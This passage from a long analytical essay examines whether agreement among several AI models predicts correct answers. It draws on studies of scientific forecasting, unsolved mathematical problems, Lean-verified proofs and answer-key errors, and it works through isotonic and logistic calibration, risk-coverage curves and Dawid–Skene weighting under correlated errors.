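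Their human comparison shows how chance can inflate measures of agreement. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22 of them (48.9%). On average, 75.1% of the specialists sided with the majority, but five people tossing coins would average 69%, because at least three out of five must agree on any two-way choice. Agreement within a panel of models needs to be corrected for chance in the same way.

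The strictest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The test involved only one system, so it can't show whether agreement among models helps.

### Direction, size and rank

A panel may be reliable about the direction of an effect but unreliable about its size. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested predictions of both. Three models proposed changes to machine-learning programs and then carried them out. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, which makes always predicting improvement a poor strategy. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. After exclusions, 269 changes remained.

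| Model | Direction right | R² | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.62 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, so it reflects how well a model separates better ideas from worse ones. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve on average about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for the idea that Kimi K3 ranks highest.

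The last column compares actual changes with predictions of a given size, which is what someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs to know. It is calculated by dividing each R² by the slope that Bansal and colleagues found when they fitted predictions to actual changes. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was about 80% as large on average, so the predictions were too big. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because all their slopes were below 1. But slopes below 1 appear with any imperfect forecaster, because the largest outcomes are partly luck. If the models exaggerate the same ideas, averaging their predictions will do little to correct this.

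The published averages give little information about how often the models are right when they all agree. If the three best models erred independently, they would be right about 98% of the time when they agreed on the direction of a change. But their individual scores are also compatible with any figure from 80% to 100%. At 80%, agreement among the three would be slightly worse evidence than Opus 5.5's answer alone. The ideas and their outcomes are public, so someone could have a panel of models predict the outcomes and count how often its unanimous predictions are right.

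### Biology, chemistry and physics

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 405 tasks from recent experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14–26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they said they were confident. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

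The models also did better on the tasks that experts considered predictable. Experts can rate predictability before the answer is known and without seeing the panel's answers, so a calibration set could sort questions by both expert rating and agreement level. If unanimous answers were right far more often on the tasks that experts thought predictable, a user would know to distrust unanimity on the rest. The SciPredict data are public, but its main analyses don't include this comparison or show whether the 15 models tend to miss the same tasks. *BioEVAL* (2026) compared which bioengineering questions each pair of 21 models got right, and found that the strongest models tended to succeed and fail on many of the same ones. The same calculation would work for predictions of experiments.

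Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their yes/no questions mix real findings with altered versions, so the preference for positive results no longer helps. Six models were right on 45–53% of findings published after their training data ended, whereas always answering no would have scored 57%.

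That result is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks, because GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on findings published before its cutoff, which could have been in its training data. The questions seem to be hard for reasons other than their answers being unknown.

All six models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by a median of 4 to 26 months. A panel's median forecast would probably be late too. But the dataset contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that each of ten advances will take between one and ten years. If we score only the two that arrive soonest, the forecaster will look too pessimistic. Some of the models' lateness therefore comes from how the researchers selected the questions.

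Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of then-unresolved questions, called the Time Capsule, partly to study agreement between models. One asked when an AI system would reach 83% on a test of using a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May 2026, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A single question is little evidence, especially since the questions that resolve first tend to be those where progress was fast. Once enough have resolved, the Time Capsule could provide the record that the proposal needs.

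### Economics

Vivalt's forecasts were much more accurate. On 862 effects (in standard deviations of the outcome) from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75–83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider. Agreement between models would therefore be worth measuring only if it predicted errors better than the width of a single model's range does.

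Vivalt doesn't report how closely the models agreed. They may well have missed the same papers, since a few papers account for much of the error. Only 16 of the roughly 190 paper-model pairs had a mean squared error above 0.10. Vivalt has kept the forecasts in a replication package, which could be used to test whether the models disagreed more on the papers they got wrong. The main difficulty is sample size, because effects from the same paper tend to be similarly hard to predict, and all 1,459 effects come from only 36 papers.

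### Are surprising results the ones models agree about and get wrong?

None of these studies appears to report how often predictions were right when all the models agreed, so they don't show whether unanimous predictions tend to fail when results are surprising. If a result counts as surprising because the models didn't expect it, they were wrong about it by definition, so a fair test needs a separate measure of surprise, such as the forecasts of human experts or the results of earlier studies.

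The available evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues included a question about a real finding that certain compounds strengthened the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated this unlikely because the claim was new and narrow, but answered yes to a false, altered version. A panel of models that all reasoned this way would agree on the conventional answer and miss the discovery.

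Unusually large effects are not necessarily harder for models to predict. Vivalt's tables imply that the four papers released in January had an average squared effect of about 0.34, compared with 0.05 in the later papers. The three models tested on the January papers had mean squared errors of only 0.03 to 0.04, about the same as for the later papers. Models may also correctly predict results that mislead people. Wen and colleagues found that, unlike their system, human specialists were often fooled when the more mathematically complex of two AI methods turned out to be worse.

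*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which language models could predict the results of many economic field experiments but did poorly on some that involved gender, ethnicity or social norms. If models from different companies share this weakness, their agreement on such topics deserves less trust than their overall record suggests.

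### Replications

A *replication* repeats a published experiment with new data, so surprise can be measured by comparing the new result with the original. The models may have read the original paper, but only the new result needs to be sealed. Publication bias also matters less if the researchers commit to reporting every outcome. Researchers have tested human forecasters on replications and other experiments, and Vivalt describes their forecasts as informative but subject to systematic errors.

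Predicting a replication is different from re-analysing the original data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had a language model re-analyse 180 published studies. The model produced usable estimates for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but came close to the original effect size in only 24%. Because the model had the data, these results measure skill at analysis rather than prediction.

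To test agreement, researchers would ask several models whether each experiment will replicate, then compare the models' accuracy when they are unanimous with their accuracy when they are split. Researchers should score predictions of success and failure separately, because if most experiments in a project replicate, a panel that always predicts success will have a good record but never identify a failure. If unanimous predictions were right 90% of the time and split ones 75% of the time, detecting the difference would take about 100 replications with unanimous predictions and 100 with split ones, which is more than most replication projects can supply.

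## Hard problems whose answers are checked later

A model's answer to an open mathematical problem resolves only when someone checks it, whereas an election or an experiment produces a result whether or not anyone looks at the models' predictions. Open problems are probably the closest a calibration set can come to questions nobody can check. But the record also depends on who checks the answers and which ones they choose to check.

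### Questions that Stack Exchange never answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million questions from 80 sites and cut these to 33,916 using simple rules, such as requiring a question to be at least two years old, have no answers and have enough views and votes.

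GPT-4o then attempted each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed the question together with the attempt three times. A question was kept only if o4-mini rated it clear, objective and solvable in principle every time. In addition, o4-mini's average estimate had to be at most 40% for the chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and at most 70% for the chance that experts would solve the question. That left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500.

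Nobody knew the answers, so the researchers built *validators*, language models that judge an answer without seeing the correct one. The main version works in three stages. A model first infers what question the answer seems to address and compares that with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any run fails.

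Nie and colleagues tuned the validators on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has known answers. They hoped that judging an answer would be easier than finding one. The best model, o3, answered only 20% of these questions correctly but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. (This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were wrong and rejecting all of them would have scored about 80% or more.)

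A more useful measure is how often an accepted answer was right. The table covers 500 answers, of which about 13% were right.

| Who had to approve the answer | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that were accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o3, single check | 22% | 50% |
| Most of five models, single check | 18% | 91% |
| All five models, single check | 25% | 32% |
| o3, three stages | 31% | 34% |
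| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages | 40% | 25% |

Three-quarters of the answers that all five models approved were wrong. Three of the five were OpenAI models, and in simple checks models tended to overrate answers from their own company's models. Requiring Gemini's approval as well as o3's seems to have helped, but the published rates imply that the two models both approved only 40 answers, 16 of them right, so the improvement could be luck.

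The validators performed similarly on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, which is some evidence of transfer. But people had managed to answer those questions. On unsolved questions fewer of the models' answers will be right, and an accepted answer then deserves less trust even if the validators work as well as before. The pair of models accepted 25% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If only 2% of answers were right instead of 13%, the share of accepted answers that were right would be

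0.02 × 0.25 / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.055) ≈ 8%,

down from 40%.

Results on the unsolved questions were similarly low. At least one model's answer passed validation on 144 of the 500 questions. By September 2025, people had checked 91 of the 144 and confirmed a correct answer to 10 (11%). Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the validators had missed. Nie and colleagues warn that wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than right. The share of the 144 with a correct answer could be anywhere from 7% to 44%, depending on the 53 unchecked questions.

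These 144 questions had 193 passing answers, so some questions had passing answers from several models. The proposal would need data on how often those answers matched and whether matching answers were right more often, but the paper doesn't report either.

Newer models have added little to this record. The UQ project's website, *About Unsolved Questions*, still lists 10 solved questions. GPT-5 has answers to 88 questions that passed validation, more than any other model listed, but none has been confirmed. This is probably more because there are too few people to check them than because all 88 are wrong.

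### When the panel contradicts the answer key

Another problem is that some known answers are wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

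Models helped find these errors. A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but had people review them before it changed anything. Epoch gives no exact figure for how often the flags were right and doesn't say whether several models had to agree on a flag.

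Some evidence suggests that models had agreed on answers that Epoch AI wrongly marked as errors. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two faulty problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both, while GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for one. All of these are OpenAI models, so this was not agreement across companies. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the whole problem set raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar.

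How far to believe a panel that contradicts the key depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose that the panel's unanimous answers are right with probability *a*, that a share *k* of the answers in the key are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. When the panel and the key differ and one of them is right, the odds that it is the panel are

[a / (1 − a)] × [k / (1 − k)].

If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, the odds in a disagreement are about 2 to 1 in the panel's favour when the panel is right 95% of the time, but 6 to 1 against it when the panel is right only 60% of the time. This may help explain why models' disagreements with the key exposed far fewer errors in the physics questions discussed earlier than in the medical ones. The physics key had already been audited, so its error rate *k* was probably low.

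Errors in the key can also lower a good panel's recorded accuracy. With *a* at 95% and *k* at 10%, a panel that was unanimous on 200 questions would be right on 190, but only about 171 of those answers would match the key, for a recorded accuracy of 86%. The validators' record has the same weakness, because any mistakes in the key to Humanity's Last Exam would tend to show up among the 24 accepted answers that counted as wrong.

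A fair audit of the answer key needs to re-examine every question on which the panel contradicts the key, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements finds only the errors that count against the panel. It misses questions where the person who wrote the key fell for the same tempting wrong answer as the models.

### What a formal proof settles

A computer can check some mathematical answers without an answer key by checking every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added assumptions, the formal statement follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, barring a bug in Lean.

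People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a conjecture is about positive integers, but someone writes it in Lean for natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. A counterexample at 0 would pass Lean's check, but the original conjecture would still be open.

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof of the statement, but the error in the written proof remained.

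Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI said an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. This would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper required control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result required five and so proved something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version proved a different bound by a different argument.

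The result itself probably still holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If a panel had been asked only whether such singularities can form, the Lean theorem would be enough to score its answer, assuming the formal statement expresses the problem correctly. Someone who wants to rely on an intermediate step in the paper still needs a human referee to check it.

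### Erdős problems and 722 manuscripts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's hundreds of problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with Astra under looser rules brought its total to five (three proofs and two disproofs), at a cost of more than $220,000.

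Agreement among models doesn't matter when Lean can check the result. Astra proved two of the problems in only one of three attempts, but a single verified proof settles a problem however many other attempts fail. The proposal could make use of the five labels. Researchers could ask a panel whether each of the remaining conjectures is true, record the answers and score them as proofs arrive. Epoch's runs can't provide this record, because a model that ran out of budget gave no answer to score.

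Even these labels should be read with some caution. Another project had already formalised 50 of the statements, but AI formalised the other 18, and Epoch was still seeking expert review of them. A mistake in a statement can make a hard problem easy, so faulty statements are more likely to appear among the solved problems than the unsolved ones.

A problem listed as open may also already have an answer that nobody has connected to it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions online (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

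On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

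The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because few of the others have been read carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof.

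The release also can't show how reliable agreement among models is, because it records only one model's claims. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, called one of those claims, a high-profile result, "a serious hallucination", but the article doesn't establish which model was right. Researchers could ask several models to judge all 722 manuscripts now, then use later corrections and Lean proofs to measure how often the models were right when they agreed.

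### Proofs that people referee

Another way to check proofs is to pay experts to read them. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026) describes the first round, which had ten problems and no formal grading. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI said at least five were probably correct, but that an attempt it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

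For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves. Two or three experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, with minor, easily corrected errors allowed. No system made substantial progress on one of the other three, a problem in metric geometry. The referees often found that the AI proofs treated routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones.

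Three systems solved the same problem in discrete geometry by adapting the same proof, which the problem's contributor had published for a similar problem. Their answers agreed and were correct, but if the earlier proof had not applied to the new problem, all three might have made the same mistake.

Expert referees disagree too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test of AI proof-checkers from these solutions, leaving out one error-prone system and keeping only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of the remaining 29 or 30 proofs, the referees agreed on 16, judging 13 flawed and 3 correct. A panel of validators could be scored against these labels, which come from research mathematics rather than an exam, but 3 correct proofs are far too few to estimate how often the panel's approval can be trusted.

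The third round came out on 14 October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five problems and was right on three of the other five.

At most one problem in the first round went unsolved by all five systems, compared with three of the ten in the second. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this difference doesn't measure a trend, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The second round's organisers had also tested the candidate problems on several leading models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. Failures on such problems are weak evidence of how often the same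 systems would all fail on ordinary research questions.

### Which claims get checked

How people choose which answers to check can make models' track records look better or worse than they should. On UQ, wrong answers were easier to settle than right ones, so the checked answers probably make the models look worse than they are. Lean has the opposite effect, because it can certify a correct claim, while a false one usually just remains unproved.

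Suppose a panel unanimously judges 1,000 mathematical claims to be true, and 700 of them are. If someone eventually settles 40% of the true claims but only 10% of the false ones, the panel will have been right on 280 of the settled claims and wrong on 30. It will appear to be right about 90% of the time, when the real figure is 70%.

Companies also choose which results to publish. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release came from thousands of attempted problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds on a typical problem or test whether other models could have predicted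 which attempts would fail.

The work needed to check a proof varies greatly, even with Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. Results in areas the library covers well take much less work to formalise, so they will be overrepresented in a record built from Lean proofs.

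Exciting claims get attention however much work they take to check. Within a month of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Bastounis and colleagues had compared individual estimates in the paper with the Lean code. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Five physicists now have the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. But it may be years before anyone carefully reads an obscure lemma in one of the 722 manuscripts.

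Checking a random sample of claims would avoid most of these distortions. Researchers can also use statistical methods to correct for uneven checking if they know how likely each claim was to be checked. Neither approach helps with claims that had no chance of being checked, which are the claims the proposal would apply the record to.

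## Turning levels of agreement into confidence scores

If nine out of ten models give the same answer, the agreement level is 90%, but the chance that the answer is right could be far higher or far lower. Suppose ten models answer a yes/no question independently and split nine to one. The dissenting vote cancels one of the nine, leaving a lead of eight. If each model is right 70% of the time on such questions, the odds in favour of the majority answer are (0.7/0.3)⁸, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. If each model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right about 4% of the time.

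Shared errors also change how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and that label matched the majority view of 100 human annotators on 290 of them (90.9%). Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on 99.99% of such pairs. Agreement is 100% in both cases, so the probability that a unanimous answer is right has to be estimated from questions that have already resolved.

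### From counts to a curve

Suppose ten models have answered 450 questions that have since resolved, and on each question at least five of the models agreed. A researcher picks 300 of the questions at random as the calibration set and keeps the other 150 for testing. The counts below are invented.

| Models that agree | Right in calibration set | 95% interval | Fitted confidence | Right in test set |
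|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 24–48% | 35% | 13 of 30 |
| 6 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 31–60% | 44% | 8 of 20 |
| 7 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% | 44% | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% | 56% | 12 of 25 |
| 9 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 54–75% | 65% | 29 of 40 |
| 10 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74–92% | 85% | 24 of 30 |

The first step is to group the calibration questions by agreement level and count the right answers in each group. Here, agreement among nine of the ten models corresponds to about 65% confidence, and the interval excludes 90%. Only ten questions had seven models in agreement, so the interval for that group runs from 17% to 69%, which is too wide to help a user much.

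The second step is to fit a curve using *isotonic regression*, which finds the curve closest to the observed rates that never falls as agreement rises. Wherever a higher agreement level has a worse record than the one below it, the method merges the two groups. Answers were right less often when seven models agreed than when six did (40% against 45%), so both levels get the combined rate of 22 out of 50, or 44%.

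A *logistic curve* has a fixed S-shape that depends on only two numbers, α and β. If *g* is the agreement level, then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βg)).

The logistic curve that best fits these counts has α = −2.66 and β = 3.88. It gives 70% when nine models agree and 77% when all ten do, compared with 65% and 85% from the counts. A logistic curve gives steadier estimates when there are few questions, but here it understates the jump in reliability between nine models and ten.

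Both methods need verified labels. Without them, one can fit a curve that predicts whether a second sample from the same model will match the first. But as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains, this calibrates a score to self-consistency, and treating the result as a probability of being right requires a further assumption.

The last step is to try the curve on the 150 test questions. A common measure is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

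ECE = Σ (questions in group / all questions) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|.

If we read the raw agreement level as a probability, we expect 36 right answers among the 40 test questions on which nine models agreed. There were 29, a gap of 7. Over all the groups the gaps add up to 27.5 questions out of 150, so the ECE is 18%. With the isotonic curve it falls to 7%. (Even a perfect curve would average about 7% on a test this small, because the counts vary by chance.)

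Real improvements can be as large as this or much smaller. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to models' stated confidence rather than to agreement. This cut one model's ECE from 0.32 to 0.04 on one dataset but only from 0.29 to 0.16 on another. A good result on test questions from the same source also doesn't show that the curve will hold on harder ones.

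### Risk and coverage

Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. In the example, the panel's overall accuracy was 58% on the calibration questions and 59% on the test set, so giving every answer 58% confidence would produce an ECE of only about 1% on the test set.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The user accepts the answers with the most agreement first, and the curve plots the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

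| Accept the answer when | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| all ten agree | 20% | 20% |
| at least nine agree | 47% | 24% |
| at least eight agree | 63% | 32% |
| always | 100% | 41% |

This curve depends only on how the answers are ranked, so converting agreement levels to confidence scores with a fitted rising function barely changes it. Calibration can correct a panel's overconfidence, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that get as much agreement.

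### Weighting models by their accuracy

An agreement level gives every model one vote, although some models are better than others. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each model's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. A typical version works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Compare each model with these provisional answers to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake.
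3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to models that seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For yes/no questions, a vote from a model that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, the better model's vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and the other two votes together multiply the odds of theirs by 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4. When the better model disagrees with both of the others, its answer has a 62% chance of being right.

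Multiplying the odds is valid only if the models are, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) puts it, conditionally independent given the true label. Suppose three of five models are copies of each other, and the copies are right 70% of the time. Treating their three identical votes as independent gives 93% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time. Without labels, the result is worse. The copies always form the majority, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100%, and later rounds do not lower it.

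A panel can include near-copies of the same predictor without anyone noticing. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) measured agreement among nine predictors, but eight of them came from four language models, each run with two prompts.

The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated models with the same error rates but independent errors. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Some of the gap may come from question difficulty rather than shared training, because the simulation used only three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about each question.

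The problem persists in much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model matched the reference answer 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. These figures imply that when two of the models agree, they are right about 95% of the time, only slightly more often than one model alone. If their errors were independent, they would be right about 99% of the time.

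Adding weak models to a panel can lower the correlation between errors without making the majority vote more accurate. A panel of six strong models and five small ones had an average error correlation of 0.19, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Hossain and colleagues also tried discounting agreement between models that tend to err together. They used small sets of labelled examples to choose between this and other rules on eight outside datasets, and plain majority voting won every time.

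The count-based curve avoids the problem because it doesn't assume independence. If ten models are copies and each is right 70% of the time, they will be unanimous on every calibration question and right on 70% of them, so the curve will give their unanimous answers a confidence of 70%. Someone with thousands of labels can use more than the agreement level. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* trained a separate program on about 3,200 labelled questions, with features such as how similar the models' answers were in meaning and each model's stated confidence. The program chose the right answer 8.1 percentage points more often than a majority vote did.

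### One model asked fifty times

Two studies from July 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about agreement. Ding's is the sceptical one, and almost all of it concerns self-consistency. Fifty-three graduate students gave models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They asked each question fifty times, collecting 265,000 samples.

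Ding measured how well self-consistency tracked whether the most common answer was right, using a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when more consistent answers are always better. The correlation was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only 0.31–0.59 on AIME and 0.20–0.38 on GPQA. The higher values on AIME make sense because it has a thousand possible answers, so wrong guesses rarely coincide.

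GPT-4.1 had the worst calibration on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.41. Its answers with at least 80% self-consistency were wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40–56%). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall and less consistent, so its consistency was a better sign that an answer was right. When the students asked it to reason step by step, its answers at that level of self-consistency were wrong 28% of the time.

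A fitted curve would fix GPT-4.1's overconfidence but wouldn't make its self-consistency very informative. The published averages imply that its most common answer was right about 52% of the time when self-consistency was at least 80%, and about 35% of the time otherwise. So the curve would mostly produce confidence scores between those two values.

Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. Both GPT-4.1 and the mini version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Shuffling also lowered the mini version's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though on only 48 questions. Asking with the options in several orders should remove this false consistency, but other errors remain. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked each question with the options in eight orders, and the ordinary language models it used for comparison were still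 wrong on 18–22% of the questions where they gave the same answer every time.

Ding's only evidence about agreement between different companies' models is the small check on 46 GPQA questions described earlier, which found shared errors. Its counts also show how often shared answers were right. GPT-4.1's most common answer matched that of each of three Claude models on 48–63% of the questions. The shared answer was wrong on ten questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, ten with Sonnet 4.6 and six with Opus 4.7. Answers shared with Opus were therefore right 73–79% of the time, while Opus alone was right on 58% of a nearly identical set. Answers shared with Haiku or Sonnet were right 55–66% of the time, no clear improvement on Sonnet's own 63%.

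### Four models asked once each

Liu is more optimistic. Liu tested a main panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics plus GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The counts below cover four of these benchmarks and are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Right when all four agree | Right when three agree | Right when two or fewer agree |
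|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 423 of 425 (99.5%) | 41 of 46 (89%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 333 of 360 (93%) | 97 of 124 (78%) | 65 of 190 (34%) |
| GPQA | 20 of 26 (77%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 30 of 136 (22%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 337 of 480 (70%) | 97 of 297 (33%) | 24 of 223 (11%) |

On every benchmark, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right. On two sets of AIME problems, all 16 unanimous answers were right. But accuracy at the same agreement level varied widely between benchmarks. Answers that three of the four models gave were right 89% of the time on MATH-500 and 33% on MMLU-Pro. Treating the agreement level as the probability that an answer is right would give an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most about 4% on MATH-500 but at least 30% on MMLU-Pro.

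Some of the errors may come from grading. Two of the six unanimous errors on GPQA were correct answers in a different format, and counting them as right raises the number of correct unanimous answers from 20 to 22 out of 26. Liu says the grader compared option letters on GPQA, but the examples in the appendix are written answers. The mathematics figures are also inconsistent, since the table implies two unanimous errors on MATH-500 but the appendix reports none on the pooled mathematics sets.

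Liu also gives a formula for how often the whole panel will agree on a wrong answer. It uses the models' average accuracy *a*, the average correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability *s* that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. For *M* models, with k = 1/ρ − 1,

P(all agree on a wrong answer) = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

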